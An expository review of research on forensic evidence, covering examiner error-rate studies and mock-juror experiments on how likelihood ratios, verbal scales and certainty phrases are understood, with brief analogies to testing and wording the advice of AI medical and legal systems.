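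A more general objection is that test conditions differ from casework. Examiners usually know they are taking a test and may take more care. They are also volunteers. The 2021 firearms study accepted only members of a professional association who worked in accredited public laboratories. Khan and Carriquiry found that, of 60 firearms experts who had appeared in court cases, only 38% were both members of the association and public employees. They also found evidence in black-box data that examiners who make more errors leave more questions unanswered.

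The difficulty of a comparison also depends on the gun. In the 2021 study, examiners rated none of the same-gun comparisons from one Beretta pistol as hard, but 62% of those from another pistol of the same model. Cuellar and colleagues calculate that the false positive rate for cartridge cases could be 18% or more after allowing for such variation, rather than at most 1.57% as published. They reviewed 28 firearms studies and concluded that all were too flawed to establish that the method is valid.

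Chumbley and colleagues argue the opposite, that errors may be rarer in real cases than in their study, because they chose guns and ammunition that produce difficult marks and participants worked without the second check that many laboratories use. Both sides have a point, and nobody knows which effects are larger. Laboratories could find out by slipping samples with known answers into ordinary work, which some have tried on a small scale. Until then, the studies show that examiners do far better than chance, but they don't justify a precise error rate. That is a reason to tell jurors both the results and how the tests differed from the case. Psychologists have tested whether jurors then give the evidence less weight.

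### An equivalent test for an AI adviser

An AI system that answers medical or legal questions is also a black box, so we have to judge its reliability mainly by testing its answers. The test questions should be like the ones people actually ask. A multiple-choice medical exam is a closed-set test, because the right diagnosis is always on the list, and its questions supply the relevant facts. A real user may forget to mention a medicine they take, or may have nothing wrong with them.

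The testers also need to get the right answers from a source independent of the system, such as a later biopsy for a suspicious mole or the eventual ruling on a legal claim. The cases must not be in the system's training data, for the same reason that Vergeer held back a third of the glass panels.

The results should be broken down by type of question, since a system could be excellent on common rashes and poor on drug interactions. Each type needs enough questions to support the error rate claimed for it. PCAST points out that a test with no errors in 100 attempts is still compatible with an error rate of 3%, and that about 3,000 attempts without an error are needed to support a claimed error rate of 1 in 1,000.

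"You should see a doctor" is a chatbot's equivalent of a forensic examiner's "inconclusive". Testers should report how often the system says it to people who turn out to be ill and how often to people who turn out to be well. If the two rates are equal, the advice may still be sensible, but it is no evidence of illness. False positives also limit how strong the system's evidence can be. If it reports a tumour in one of every 100 healthy scans, its report of a tumour can't have a likelihood ratio above 100, however certain its wording.

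AI systems are easier to test than people in some ways. A system can answer thousands of questions in a day, and there are no participants to drop out halfway. But the results apply only to the version tested, and developers replace their models often, so they would have to repeat the test each time.

Developers should test how often AI advisers are right, even though the users, like the patients in PCAST's reply about doctors, ask for advice willingly and for their own benefit. Patients usually know when they are accepting a doctor's hunch, but someone who reads a fluent answer from a chatbot can't tell whether it is a hunch unless the developer has measured how often such answers are right and the system reports the result.

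## Experiments on whether lay people understand likelihood ratios

An expert can calculate a likelihood ratio from good data, test the method on known samples and still mislead jurors who don't understand what the figure means. Researchers have tested lay people's understanding of likelihood ratios since the 1990s, mostly with volunteers who read about an invented trial. The 2025 review by Morrison and colleagues covers 17 papers in which people received numerical likelihood ratios, many of which compared them with random-match probabilities or phrases from a verbal scale. The reviewers started from papers they knew and followed up the references. They had written several of the papers themselves.

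### A typical experiment

For *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, Thompson and Newman (2015) recruited 541 Americans through a website for small paid tasks. Participants read about a sexual assault in a woman's home. The police suspected Brian Kelly because somebody had seen him nearby, but the victim couldn't identify him, he didn't fit her first description of the attacker, and he had a plausible alibi. The crime laboratory had tried to compare either his DNA with a trace on the bathroom tap or his shoe with a print on the bathroom floor, and the result was inconclusive. Participants gave a verdict, and 3.6% voted to convict. They also estimated how likely Kelly was to be guilty, which supplied their prior odds.

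The researchers then told participants to suppose that the comparison had incriminated Kelly after all. Each participant read the expert's conclusion in one of three formats and at one of two strengths. The DNA versions went roughly like this:

| Format | Moderate evidence | Very strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random-match probability | One person in 100 has a consistent profile | One person in a million has a consistent profile |
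| Likelihood ratio | The results are 100 times more likely if the DNA came from Kelly than from a random person | The results are a million times more likely |
| Verbal scale | "Moderate support" for the DNA being Kelly's | "Very strong support" |

Under cross-examination, the expert admitted that the figure or phrase accounted only for coincidence, not for laboratory error or planted evidence. Participants then gave a second verdict and a second estimate of guilt, which supplied their posterior odds.

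A person's effective likelihood ratio is their posterior odds divided by their prior odds, and it shows how much weight they gave the evidence. Suppose a participant first thinks Kelly is twice as likely to be innocent as guilty (odds of guilt of 1 to 2), and after hearing the expert thinks he is three times as likely to be guilty as innocent (3 to 1). The participant's effective likelihood ratio is 3 divided by 0.5, or 6. If the expert gave a likelihood ratio of 100, the participant moved much less than Bayes' rule requires.

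Morrison and colleagues use effective ratios in two tests of understanding. People who understand likelihood ratios should give more weight to a larger ratio than to a smaller one, and their effective ratio should equal the one the expert presented. They should also avoid known reasoning errors, such as the prosecutor's fallacy.

### Sensitivity to stronger evidence

Eleven of the papers examined whether people give more weight to stronger evidence, and nearly all found that they do, whether its strength is stated in numbers or in words. Morrison and colleagues call this a low bar. They also doubt that people respond to the size of the number as these results suggest.

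Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013), in *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, described an invented theft trial to 494 people. The experts' evidence about a shoe mark had a likelihood ratio of 4.5, 450 or 495,000. Participants gave more weight to 450 than to 4.5, but no more to 495,000 than to 450, although 495,000 is 1,100 times as large. In a later experiment with five ratios, Ribeiro and colleagues found that people responded similarly to 5 and 55, and similarly to 550, 5,500 and 550,000.

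Morrison and colleagues suggest that people sort likelihood ratios into small and large ones, with the boundary somewhere between 100 and 450. Most experiments used only two ratios, one on each side of that boundary, so they would have found a difference in responses even if people ignore differences within each group. If Morrison and colleagues are right, jurors would respond to a ratio of 500,000 as they would to one of 500, however carefully the expert had established the larger figure.

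Part of this pattern may arise because Ribeiro's participants answered in percentages. A perfect reasoner who starts with prior odds of 1 to 10 would answer 99.8% after hearing a ratio of 5,500 and 99.998% after hearing 550,000, which are almost the same. But that reasoner would answer 33% after hearing a ratio of 5 and 85% after hearing 55, and the participants treated these ratios alike too. Martire and colleagues let people state any odds they liked, so percentages can't explain their result.

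The reviewers guessed the boundary after seeing the results, and nobody has yet designed an experiment to test it. Some findings don't fit this boundary. In a 1996 experiment, people did not distinguish a ratio of 100 from one of 1,000, and Thompson and Newman's participants gave shoeprint evidence no more weight when the ratio was a million than when it was 100.

People do better when they can compare two figures directly. In a 2018 experiment, researchers asked participants which was stronger evidence, a random-match probability of 1 in 100,000 or one of 1 in 10 million, and only 18% chose the wrong one. But jurors usually hear only one figure for one piece of evidence, much as someone who asks a chatbot about a test result gets one answer.

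### Effective ratios far below the presented ones

Nine papers compared effective ratios with the presented ones. The comparison assumes the rule that Cuellar recommends, in which jurors multiply their own prior odds by the expert's ratio. On average, people almost always changed their odds less than this rule requires, and usually much less. When the presented ratio was a million, the median effective ratio was often below ten. Results were similar for likelihood ratios, random-match probabilities and verbal scales.

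Participants also tended to give smaller ratios much less weight than their stated values warranted. In a 2002 experiment by Nance and Morris, the expert presented a ratio of 25, and the median effective ratio was between 4.5 and 9. In 2021, Bali and colleagues presented a ratio of 100 in three formats, and the median effective ratio was below 10 in each.

Such gaps could easily change a verdict. A juror who starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the defendant is the source and hears a ratio of a million should end with odds of 1,000 to 1. If the juror's effective ratio is ten, they end with odds of 1 to 100 and still think the defendant is almost certainly not the source.

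Two kinds of aid did little to close the gap. Nance and Morris gave some participants a chart showing the posterior probability for each prior. Those participants gave the evidence slightly less weight, if anything, with a median between 4.1 and 5.4. In one experiment, showing people the whole verbal scale did not bring their answers into line with Bayes' rule. It seemed to in a 2016 experiment, but the researchers measured prior beliefs on an eight-step scale and posterior beliefs on a different five-step scale, and Morrison and colleagues could not understand how the researchers had calculated effective ratios from the two.

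### Whether people really undervalue the evidence

Lay people's effective ratios can be low for reasons other than undervaluing forensic evidence. One reason is that in seven of the papers, researchers asked participants about guilt, although the expert's ratio concerned the source of a sample. Suppose that one innocent suspect in 20 would have left a shoe mark on the windowsill for an ordinary reason, such as cleaning the window. Then even a participant who is certain that the suspect's shoe made the mark should multiply the odds of guilt by at most 20. A participant who reasons this way would score poorly despite having understood the evidence.

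The response scale also limits what people can express. Someone who answers in whole percentages between 1% and 99% cannot have an effective ratio above 9,801, so their answers cannot match a presented ratio of a million. Stating odds removes this limit, but people then have to produce a large number themselves. Most of Thompson and Newman's participants who stated odds typed a one- or two-digit number.

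Thompson and Newman had about half of their participants choose from a list of 17 options instead of stating odds. The list ran from "impossible" to "certain", and nearly every step multiplied the odds by about ten. Both groups read the same case and testimony. Participants who used the list responded as if the likelihood ratio was about 10 for moderate evidence and about 100 for very strong evidence. The median effective ratio among those who stated odds was only 1.5.

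The difference shows that at least one of these measures misrepresents what people think. Thompson and Newman suspect that stating odds makes people look less sensible than they are. Morrison and colleagues suspect that people who see a list pick a position on it, such as two-thirds of the way up, and would pick the same position even if the numbers beside the options were different.

Participants may also have doubted the expert, and sometimes they should. Thompson and Newman examined this by asking each person how likely it was that an innocent man would be incriminated through coincidence (c), a laboratory error (e) or planted evidence (f). If a guilty man's sample always produces a reported match, the likelihood ratio that a person ought to use is

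likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ [f + c(1 − f) + e(1 − c)(1 − f)]

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one of the three things happens, which is nearly the sum of their separate chances when all three are small. A participant who accepts the expert's 1 in a million for coincidence, but puts laboratory error and planted evidence at 1 in 1,000 each, should use a ratio of about 500. A laboratory's error rate limits the strength of DNA evidence by the same arithmetic.

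With DNA, participants who used the list of options changed their minds about as much as their own estimates implied. Their doubts explained why they discounted the expert's figure. With shoeprints, they moved about one and a half steps too little on the list, giving the evidence about one-thirtieth of the weight their own estimates implied. Participants who stated odds fell much further short of their estimates, which implied a median ratio of 98.

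People therefore seem likely to undervalue shoeprint evidence, while the result for DNA depends on how the question is asked. Thompson and Newman propose that people also judge how credible a type of evidence is. Television dramas present DNA as definitive proof, and few people know much about shoeprint comparison. After hearing the same statistics, 24.1% of participants in the DNA version convicted Kelly, against 9.9% in the shoeprint version. Participants who had heard that one person in 100 would share the DNA profile put the chance of a coincidental match at a little under 1 in 1,000 on average, which is lower than the expert's figure. Participants in the shoeprint version thought a coincidental match was more likely than the expert had said. Similarly, *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, a survey of 897 mock jurors, found fewer guilty decisions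 for voice comparison than for fingerprints.

Participants thought laboratory errors and planted evidence were less likely when the expert gave a stronger figure, although the expert had told them that the figure didn't cover either possibility. This is a mistake, because the rarity of a DNA profile has no bearing on whether somebody mixed up two tubes, and it favours the prosecution. A chatbot that gives a precise figure for one part of an answer could similarly lead readers to think the rest is reliable.

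Lund and Iyer deny that Bayes' rule tells jurors to adopt an expert's likelihood ratio, so they would reject judging jurors by whether their own ratios match the expert's. Even those who disagree with them can accept that a juror should give less weight to an expert who seems unreliable. The experiments would be easier to interpret if researchers asked participants two questions, as Morrison and colleagues recommend. Participants would first state their own posterior odds, then work out what the odds would be if they took the expert's ratio at face value. A participant who answers the second question correctly but gives lower odds for the first has understood the expert but disagrees.

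### The weak-evidence effect

Low-strength evidence can move people in the wrong direction, which is called the weak-evidence effect. Martire and colleagues told participants in the theft trial that the evidence gave "weak or limited" support to the prosecution's hypothesis, and the participants tended to think the defendant less likely to be guilty than before. The phrase stood for a likelihood ratio of 4.5, which should have raised their odds of guilt. According to Perkins, in *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, participants who got the number itself generally moved slightly towards guilt.

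A second experiment with 411 people included evidence that favoured the defendant. The effect did not appear with that evidence, so "weak" support for innocence did not make people think the defendant guilty.

Martire and colleagues think jurors' expectations explain this result. Jurors presumably expect a prosecutor to bring something substantial, so when the expert offers only weak support, they may infer that the case is poor. But a juror who reasons this way counts the weakness twice, because a ratio of 4.5 already reflects how far the finding falls short of what a guilty person's shoe might have produced. The word "weak" is also usually a criticism in ordinary English, as when someone calls an argument weak.

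In 2014 Martire and three of the same colleagues compared four ways of presenting weak evidence against a defendant. Morrison and colleagues report what share of participants showed the effect with each format.

| How the expert presented the evidence | Participants who showed the weak-evidence effect |
|---|---|
| Words alone ("weak or limited" support) | 64% |
| The same words, with the whole verbal scale | 32% |
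| A cross on a line, just past the "neutral" midpoint | 38% |
| A number | 13% |

The experiment split 404 participants across these four formats and two strengths of evidence, so each percentage probably comes from about 50 people. That is too few to tell 32% from 38%, but the difference between 64% and 13% is much too large to be chance. Some of the 13% may have been careless. In Thompson and Newman's experiment, where no expert called the evidence weak, 6% to 8% of participants also moved towards innocence after reading evidence of guilt.

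These results support the Forensic Science Regulator's requirement that experts show the whole scale whenever they use a phrase from it. Readers have less reason to take "weak" support as a point for the defence if they can see that it is the lowest of six grades and that the other side has separate grades. Even so, the effect remained common.

AI systems often use this kind of language. If a chatbot tells a user that there is "weak evidence" that a new medicine is causing their rash, the phrase may mean that the medicine is slightly more likely to be the cause than it seemed before. A reader who reacts like Martire's participants would conclude that the medicine probably isn't the cause and keep taking it. The 17 papers cover only DNA, fingerprints, shoe marks and voice recordings, so we can't assume that 64% of patients would make this mistake. But a developer could easily avoid the phrase,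 for example by writing "this makes the medicine somewhat more likely to be the cause".

### How common the prosecutor's fallacy is

The prosecutor's fallacy, reading a likelihood ratio as if it were the posterior odds, has caused problems in real trials. Lawyers Weekly's *Statistical theatre* describes *R v Keir*, a 2002 Australian case about bone fragments that police found beneath a house. The DNA findings were about 660,000 times more likely if the bones came from a child of a particular couple than if they came from a child of a random Australian couple. The jury in effect heard this as odds of 660,000 to 1 that the bones were the dead woman's, and the appeal court identified the fallacy.

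How often jurors make the same mistake on their own is much less clear, because the measured rate depends on how researchers test for it. Thompson and Newman asked participants whether each of several statements was a correct interpretation of the expert's testimony. Two of the statements contained the fallacy. In the DNA version with moderate evidence, these were that the DNA was 100 times more likely to have come from Kelly than from a random person, and that there was only one chance in 100 that it came from anybody else. Of the participants who had heard a likelihood ratio, 86% accepted at least one of the two statements, compared with 78% of those who had heard a random-match probability and 26% of those who had heard the verbal scale.

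Morrison and colleagues suspect that the task itself produced these figures, which at face value strongly favour words over numbers. The expert had said that the *results* were 100 times more likely if the DNA came from Kelly, and the fallacious statement differs from this by only a few words. People who had heard the likelihood ratio were most inclined to accept the statement that resembled it, and people who had heard the random-match probability, the "one chance in 100" version. They may have skimmed the statement and recognised a familiar phrase. Participants in the verbal group had never heard a number, so they could reject both statements without understanding why they are wrong.

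When Bali and colleagues used a single fallacious statement in 2021, the advantage of words mostly disappeared. Among people who had read the verbal scale, 84% failed to reject the statement, compared with 93% for likelihood ratios and 74% for random-match probabilities.

Researchers have also measured the fallacy by looking for it in people's own probability estimates. Someone who hears a likelihood ratio of 25 and commits the fallacy would put the probability at 96%, which corresponds to odds of 25 to 1. In the 2002 experiment by Nance and Morris, only 8% of those who heard the likelihood ratio gave that answer. The rate was only 2% among those who heard a random-match probability, which the researchers had worded to discourage the fallacy. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, used the same approach with likelihood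 ratios and found rates of 13% and 17% in two groups.

| Experiment | Task | Likelihood ratio | Random-match probability | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and Newman | Judge two fallacious statements | 86% | 78% | 26% |
| Bali and colleagues | Judge one fallacious statement | 93% | 74% | 84% |
| Nance and Morris | Estimate a probability | 8% | 2% | not tested |
| Thompson and colleagues | Estimate odds | 13% to 17% | not tested | not tested |

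A third approach can count a correct answer as the fallacy. Participants in two Dutch experiments judged whether there was more than a 50% chance that a fingermark came from the suspect. When the expert had presented a likelihood ratio of five million, about 40% agreed, and the researchers in one of the experiments counted this as the fallacy. But with that ratio, the probability is above 50% whenever the prior odds are above 1 to five million, so anyone with almost any sensible prior odds should agree.

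The low rates from people's own estimates are probably closer to how often jurors commit the fallacy unprompted, though they may leave out people who partly commit it, for example by moving part of the way from their own estimate towards the expert's number. The high rates also matter because a lawyer can state the fallacy to jurors in words that sound much like the expert's, and the experiments suggest that most jurors would not notice the difference.

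Verdicts also varied with the fallacious statements that participants accepted. Thompson and Newman also tested the defence attorney's fallacy, using a statement that the match had little value because many others could have left the sample. Kelly was convicted by 32% of participants who accepted only the prosecutor's fallacy, 3% of those who accepted only the defence version, and 15% of those who accepted neither. This doesn't prove that the fallacies changed anyone's verdict, since people who already think Kelly is guilty may be readier to accept a statement that sounds bad for him. Another 28% of participants accepted both statements, although one exaggerates the evidence and the other dismisses it, which suggests that many of them weren't thinking hard about the wording.

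The same participants rated their own understanding of the evidence at 6 out of 7 on average, although nearly two-thirds of them had accepted at least one statement of the prosecutor's fallacy. AI developers who ask users whether an answer was clear should expect similarly overconfident replies.

### Explaining the likelihood ratio

Most of the experiments gave participants a likelihood ratio with no explanation, which is hardly a fair test because in court a lawyer would normally ask the expert what the number means. Thompson, Grady and Morrison therefore had participants watch a video of an expert testifying about a voice recording. The expert presented a ratio of 30 or 3,000, and for some participants also explained what a likelihood ratio is and how to use it to update odds.

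When a person's prior odds are 1 to 1, Bayes' rule and the prosecutor's fallacy give the same answer. Many participants chose those odds, so the published rates leave out people whose answers could have come from either one.

| | With explanation | Without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Effective ratio equal to the presented ratio | 7 of 232 (3.0%) | 2 of 272 (0.74%) |
| Answer consistent with the prosecutor's fallacy | 31 of 232 (13%) | 47 of 272 (17%) |

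The explanation may have helped a little, but the fourfold difference in the top row is based on only nine people across both groups who matched the expert's ratio. The difference in the bottom row is small enough to be due to chance. Thompson and colleagues concluded that they had no convincing evidence that the explanation improved understanding. More than 80% of each group neither followed Bayes' rule exactly nor committed the fallacy, and most participants gave the evidence less weight than the expert's figure warranted.

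The first example in the explanation may have hindered understanding. It used prior odds of 1, where the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio, so participants could have concluded that the two are always equal. It also used a likelihood ratio of 4, while participants then had to apply the method to ratios of 30 or 3,000. Morrison and colleagues still expect a good explanation to help, and they want future experiments to explain the ratio that the expert presents, using prior odds well away from 1. Their expectation is reasonable, but so far it rests on one trial with disappointing results.

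The video experiment also gave some evidence that people discount an expert they doubt. Participants who rated the expert as more credible, and the methods as more valid, tended to have higher effective ratios. Those with higher prior odds tended to have lower effective ratios, perhaps because they were reluctant to end up nearly certain. A juror might reasonably refuse to reach odds of thousands to one based on a single witness's testimony.

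### No format has proved best

Morrison and colleagues conclude that the research does not show which format is best. With every format, lay people respond somewhat to the strength of the evidence, but their effective likelihood ratios are far too low by the standard of Bayes' rule. Numbers are better than words at avoiding the weak-evidence effect. Words may be better at avoiding the prosecutor's fallacy, but the support for that advantage comes mainly from Thompson and Newman's statement task, and Bali's experiment casts doubt on it.

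The reviewers nevertheless recommend that future research concentrate on numerical likelihood ratios, perhaps with a phrase alongside. They recommend this on theoretical grounds, because the phrases on a verbal scale are only conventions and random-match probabilities don't suit most kinds of evidence. No paper tested sentences that state a likelihood ratio in words, such as "the observations are much more probable if the suspect's shoe made the mark", so all the results for words come from phrases about "support".

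Format may matter less when people have more to read. In 2025, Bali and Martire gave participants an entire expert report instead of a short extract and asked how much weight they would give it. *Current state*, a review of research on DNA transfer, reports that the answers did not differ significantly whether the report gave a likelihood ratio, a random-match probability, a verbal phrase or a categorical conclusion. The review treats this as a reason to use likelihood ratios, since they are logically sound and do not seem harder to understand.

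The finding can also be interpreted less favorably. The likelihood ratio in that experiment was 1,000, and a categorical conclusion implies far stronger evidence. If readers give both the same weight, they have missed the difference between strong evidence and a claim of certainty. An examiner who switches to likelihood ratios would be more accurate, but the reader might not be better informed.

Nearly all the experiments used written testimony and recorded the answers of individuals, not of groups that had deliberated. Jury researchers have good reason to worry about these limitations, but they matter less for AI advice, because a person who asks a chatbot about a test result is usually alone and reading. In other ways the experiments are less like AI advice, because participants were judging a stranger, had nothing at stake and could not ask the expert a question.

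No experiment from 2026 seems to have compared wordings for likelihood ratios. *Fooling Yourself* (July 2026) describes a related experiment in which people update their beliefs over ten rounds. Some participants try to work out which of two urns a series of balls came from, and others try to solve a series of thefts in a small town. The researchers tell everyone exactly how probable each clue is under each hypothesis, and these probabilities are the same for the urns and the thefts. Some clues have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they should change nobody's mind. The design involves no expert whom participants might distrust, and the researchers can compare the two versions to measure how much the story affects people's use of a known likelihood ratio.

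## Experiments on certainty phrases, error rates and cross-examination

Reformers who campaigned against "match" and "reasonable scientific certainty" assumed that jurors would give forensic evidence less weight if experts described it more modestly. In 2009 the National Research Council warned that forensic terms could have a "profound effect" on jurors. Few studies had tested this assumption, and none had tested it for fingerprints until Garrett and Mitchell's *How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence* (2013). Brandon Garrett, who with Neufeld had read the trial transcripts of wrongly convicted people, also ran many of the later experiments.

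### Fifteen ways to report a fingerprint

Garrett and Mitchell recruited 1,252 people online, mostly from the United States and India. Participants read that a masked robber with a gun had held up a convenience store. Police had arrested someone nearby, but found none of the proceeds, and the clerk couldn't identify the robber. One group read nothing more. Each of 15 other groups, with 75 to 80 people in each, also read a fingerprint examiner's conclusion in a different wording. Participants then rated how likely the defendant was to be the robber, from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely), and all but the first group gave the probability that the defendant had left prints at the scene. These are nine of the 16 results:

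| Examiner's conclusion | Defendant was the robber (1 to 7) | Defendant left the prints |
|---|---|---|
| No fingerprint evidence | 3.16 | not asked |
| The print "matched" | 4.54 | 64% |
| "Very likely" the source | 4.36 | 62% |
| Same source, "to a reasonable degree of scientific certainty" | 4.26 | 60% |
| Same source, and the chance of two people sharing a print is 1 in 10⁸⁶ | 4.57 | 67% |
| Identified, but the print could have come from someone else | 3.50 | 49% |
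| "Cannot exclude" the defendant | 3.56 | 50% |
| Inconclusive | 3.03 | 38% |
| Left thumb excluded | 3.06 | 42% |

A former FBI supervisor gave the figure of 1 in 10⁸⁶ in testimony. It is absurdly strong, but it persuaded people no more than "matched" did. Ratings averaged 4.38 for the five plain conclusions and 4.45 for the six stronger ones. With about 860 people in that comparison, the stronger wording is unlikely to have changed the rating by much more than a quarter of a point, whereas a plain match raised it by more than a full point.

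Garrett and Mitchell think people sort testimony into "match" and "no match" and ignore most of the examiner's elaboration. About 93% of participants already believed that every person's fingerprints are unique, so the examiner had little need to say so. But even when told of a match, participants on average still saw a one-in-three chance that the defendant had not left the print.

When the examiner conceded that the print could have come from someone else, ratings fell close to the rating with no fingerprint evidence. That is too low, because false identifications were rare in the large tests of fingerprint examiners. An identification is still strong evidence after the examiner admits that errors happen.

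Participants also gave the exclusion surprisingly little weight. They thought the defendant was about as likely to be guilty as when there was no fingerprint evidence, perhaps because they assumed the prosecution had other evidence. The wording ruled out only the left thumb, which may explain part of the 42%.

### Firearms testimony and the phrases that courts approved

In *Mock Jurors’ Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony*, Garrett, Scurich and Crozier (2020) asked 1,420 participants for a verdict after they read a summary of a criminal case. Each summary included one of seven conclusions about a bullet. Five stated a match in different words, including "I identified the crime scene bullet as having been fired by the defendant's gun" and the "reasonable degree of ballistic certainty" that some judges had required. The other two were an inconclusive result and a statement that the defendant's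 gun "cannot be excluded".

All five ways of stating a match roughly tripled the rate of guilty verdicts compared with the inconclusive result, and the differences in wording did not affect verdicts. "Cannot be excluded" doubled the rate. Garrett and colleagues conclude that the modified language endorsed by practitioners "did not affect guilty verdicts" (quoted in DeLara, *Firearms Testimony*).

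In *Abruquah*, Maryland's highest court said that the examiner could have used "consistent with". Garrett, Scurich and Faigman (2025), in *Ineffectiveness of the “Consistent with” Judicial Limitation on Forensic Firearm Identification Testimony*, tested that phrase. Participants read a case file and an instruction on the standard of proof, then decided whether the state had proved beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant fired a gun in a public place. Stetson University's *Words Count* (2025) gives the results of the second study, as quoted in an Illinois court ruling:

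| Examiner's wording | Guilty votes |
|---|---|
| Identification | 47.3% |
| "Consistent with" | 47.6% |
| "Cannot exclude" | 32.7% |

In *State v. Kimberley*, the Illinois judge relied partly on this experiment when he decided in July 2025 that no rewording of the examiner's opinion about the gun would be adequate. He barred the opinion and allowed only evidence that the cartridge cases were all .40 calibre.

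The experiment also supports Cole and colleagues' view that "consistent with" can be as damaging as an outright claim of a match. Their count of wrongful convictions couldn't establish this. In a 2008 bite mark experiment that Garrett and Mitchell describe, "matched" and "consistent with" both persuaded people more than "probable" or "reasonable scientific certainty", although experts regard the last two as stronger claims.

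"Cannot exclude" reduced convictions, but it is an imprecise description of the evidence because it is true of every gun the examiner failed to rule out. An examiner who uses it for an identification, which had a likelihood ratio of about 80 in the 2021 firearms test, leaves out most of the finding's strength. The phrase can also still suggest a match. *Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models* (Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues, 2025) reports that the examiner in the 2020 experiment explained the phrase by saying that some agreement between the marks suggested the same tool.

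People may not notice even several departures from approved wording. Springer, a research assistant at a US centre for forensic statistics, describes an experiment that varied how many reporting guidelines the expert's testimony broke. Verdicts differed only between testimony that broke none and testimony that broke four or five.

### Categorical conclusions and probabilities

Replacing a categorical conclusion with a probability is a bigger change than swapping one certainty phrase for another, but experiments on its effect have had mixed results. In a 2009 experiment on hair evidence, hearing "match" instead of a probability made people think the defendant was more likely to be the source. Jonathan Koehler found no such difference for shoe prints in 2011.

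Garrett, Mitchell and Scurich used the US Defense Forensic Science Center's model language for reporting a statistical analysis of fingerprints in *Comparing Categorical and Probabilistic Fingerprint Evidence*. People rated the defendant's guilt similarly whether they received strong probabilistic evidence or a categorical conclusion. They gave lower ratings for the weaker probabilistic evidence, but did not otherwise distinguish between prints with different match probabilities. Kadane and Koehler also found in *Certainty & Uncertainty in Reporting Fingerprint Evidence* (2018) that people gave less weight to a weaker conclusion, and that they gave very strong language no more weight than an ordinary statement that the defendant was the source.

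These results fit Morrison and colleagues' suggestion that people sort likelihood ratios into small and large ones. If so, an examiner who switches from "match" to a large number would change the jury's view little. The switch could matter more when the evidence is only moderately strong because, unlike "match", a number can show moderate strength.

### A large likelihood ratio against an alibi

If jurors mistook a large DNA likelihood ratio for the odds of guilt, they might ignore evidence that the suspect was somewhere else. Ribeiro, Tangen and McKimmie (2020), in *Does DNA evidence in the form of a likelihood ratio*, tested this with a murder case loosely based on the FBI's misidentification of Brandon Mayfield. Police had found DNA under the victim's fingernails. Some participants read that the finding had a likelihood ratio of 5,500 (first experiment, 591 people) or 5.5 million (second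 experiment, 584 people). The rest read that the laboratory was still analysing the sample.

Each participant also read one of six alibis. In the weakest, the suspect at first couldn't remember where he had been, then said he had gone for a walk. In the strongest, he had been abroad for a week as a groomsman at a friend's wedding, and border records and time-stamped photographs confirmed it.

The researchers had predicted that people who saw a likelihood ratio would disregard the alibi. Instead, stronger alibis lowered their ratings of guilt more than they lowered the ratings of people who saw no ratio. Without the wedding alibi, the two groups responded to the alibis about equally. People who saw a ratio were also more likely to think that the laboratory might have made an error, especially when the alibi was strong. This is sensible because a laboratory mix-up is one of the few remaining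 explanations for a DNA match if the suspect was abroad.

However, people responded almost identically to ratios of 5,500 and 5.5 million, although the second is 1,000 times as large. The two figures come from separate experiments, and a scale from 0 to 100 leaves little room to express the difference. But the average ratings were not all near the top of the scale, so people could have responded more strongly to the larger ratio.

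### Admitting errors and giving error rates

Garrett and Mitchell ran a second experiment, with 689 Americans, to examine admissions of error more closely. They moved the fingerprint to the robber's gun because some earlier participants had pointed out that the defendant might have been a customer in the shop. In some versions, the examiner said he had never made a mistake and that the chance that someone else had left the print was "infinitesimal". In others, he said that examiners sometimes make mistakes and that the defendant might not have left the print.

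The admission lowered the average guilt rating from 5.41 to 4.91, and the estimated probability that the defendant had left the print from 76% to 68%. Without fingerprint evidence, the rating was 3.30, so the admission removed about a quarter of the fingerprint's effect. In the first experiment, a similar admission had removed about three-quarters of the effect of a plain match. Admitting that errors are possible therefore makes people more cautious, but by an unpredictable amount, perhaps because it doesn't tell them how common the errors are.

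Every examiner in the second experiment said something about errors, so the boast could have raised the ratings, but this is unlikely because stronger claims had not raised them in the first experiment. Saying that another source was a "practical impossibility" again had no effect on ratings of guilt, though it made people slightly more confident in their ratings (3.63 against 3.50 on a five-point scale).

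An error rate is more informative than an admission that errors are possible, but people don't always use it. In 1995 Koehler and colleagues told participants that the probability of a laboratory error was about 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50, and neither figure affected verdicts. Ribeiro, McKimmie and Tangen (2022) presented errors in more detail in *Diagnostic information produces better calibrated judgments about forensic comparison evidence*. In their first experiment, with 738 people, some participants read one of five likelihood ratios for a fingerprint. Others read that the examiner had declared a match, along with the results of a test in which fingerprint examiners judged 100 matching and 100 non-matching pairs. Depending on the version, the examiners got between 50 and 99 of each right.

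Ratings rose much more steeply with the examiners' accuracy than with the likelihood ratio. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that people are more sensitive to the strength of evidence when they get this "diagnostic information". But the two sets of figures represent very different strengths of evidence. If an examiner is right about 75 of 100 matching pairs and 75 of 100 non-matching pairs, the likelihood ratio is only 75 ÷ 25, or 3. The table shows what a perfect reasoner would answer, starting from even odds.

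| Test accuracy | Implied likelihood ratio | Correct answer | Likelihood ratio given instead | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 5 | 83% |
| 63% | 1.7 | 63% | 55 | 98% |
| 75% | 3 | 75% | 550 | 99.8% |
| 88% | 7.3 | 88% | 5,500 | 99.98% |
| 99% | 99 | 99% | 550,000 | 99.9998% |

Starting from even odds, a perfect reasoner would therefore also respond more to the accuracy figures. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the two scales are not equivalent and analysed each separately, but a fair comparison would still need to express the same strengths in both formats.

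Their second experiment, with 499 people, is more informative because some participants got both kinds of information. These were the average estimates of the probability that the print was the defendant's:

| Information given | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of 5.5 million alone | 84% |
| The same ratio, and examiners 63% accurate | 66% |
| Examiners 63% accurate, with no ratio | 63% |
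| The same ratio, and examiners 99% accurate | 90% |

People largely discounted the enormous ratio once they knew that examiners often got such comparisons wrong. They were right to, because the error rate limits how strong the evidence can be. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that people used these error rates, and ignored Koehler's, because the description of a test made them easier to understand. It may also matter that 37 errors in 100 are much harder to overlook than one in 50.

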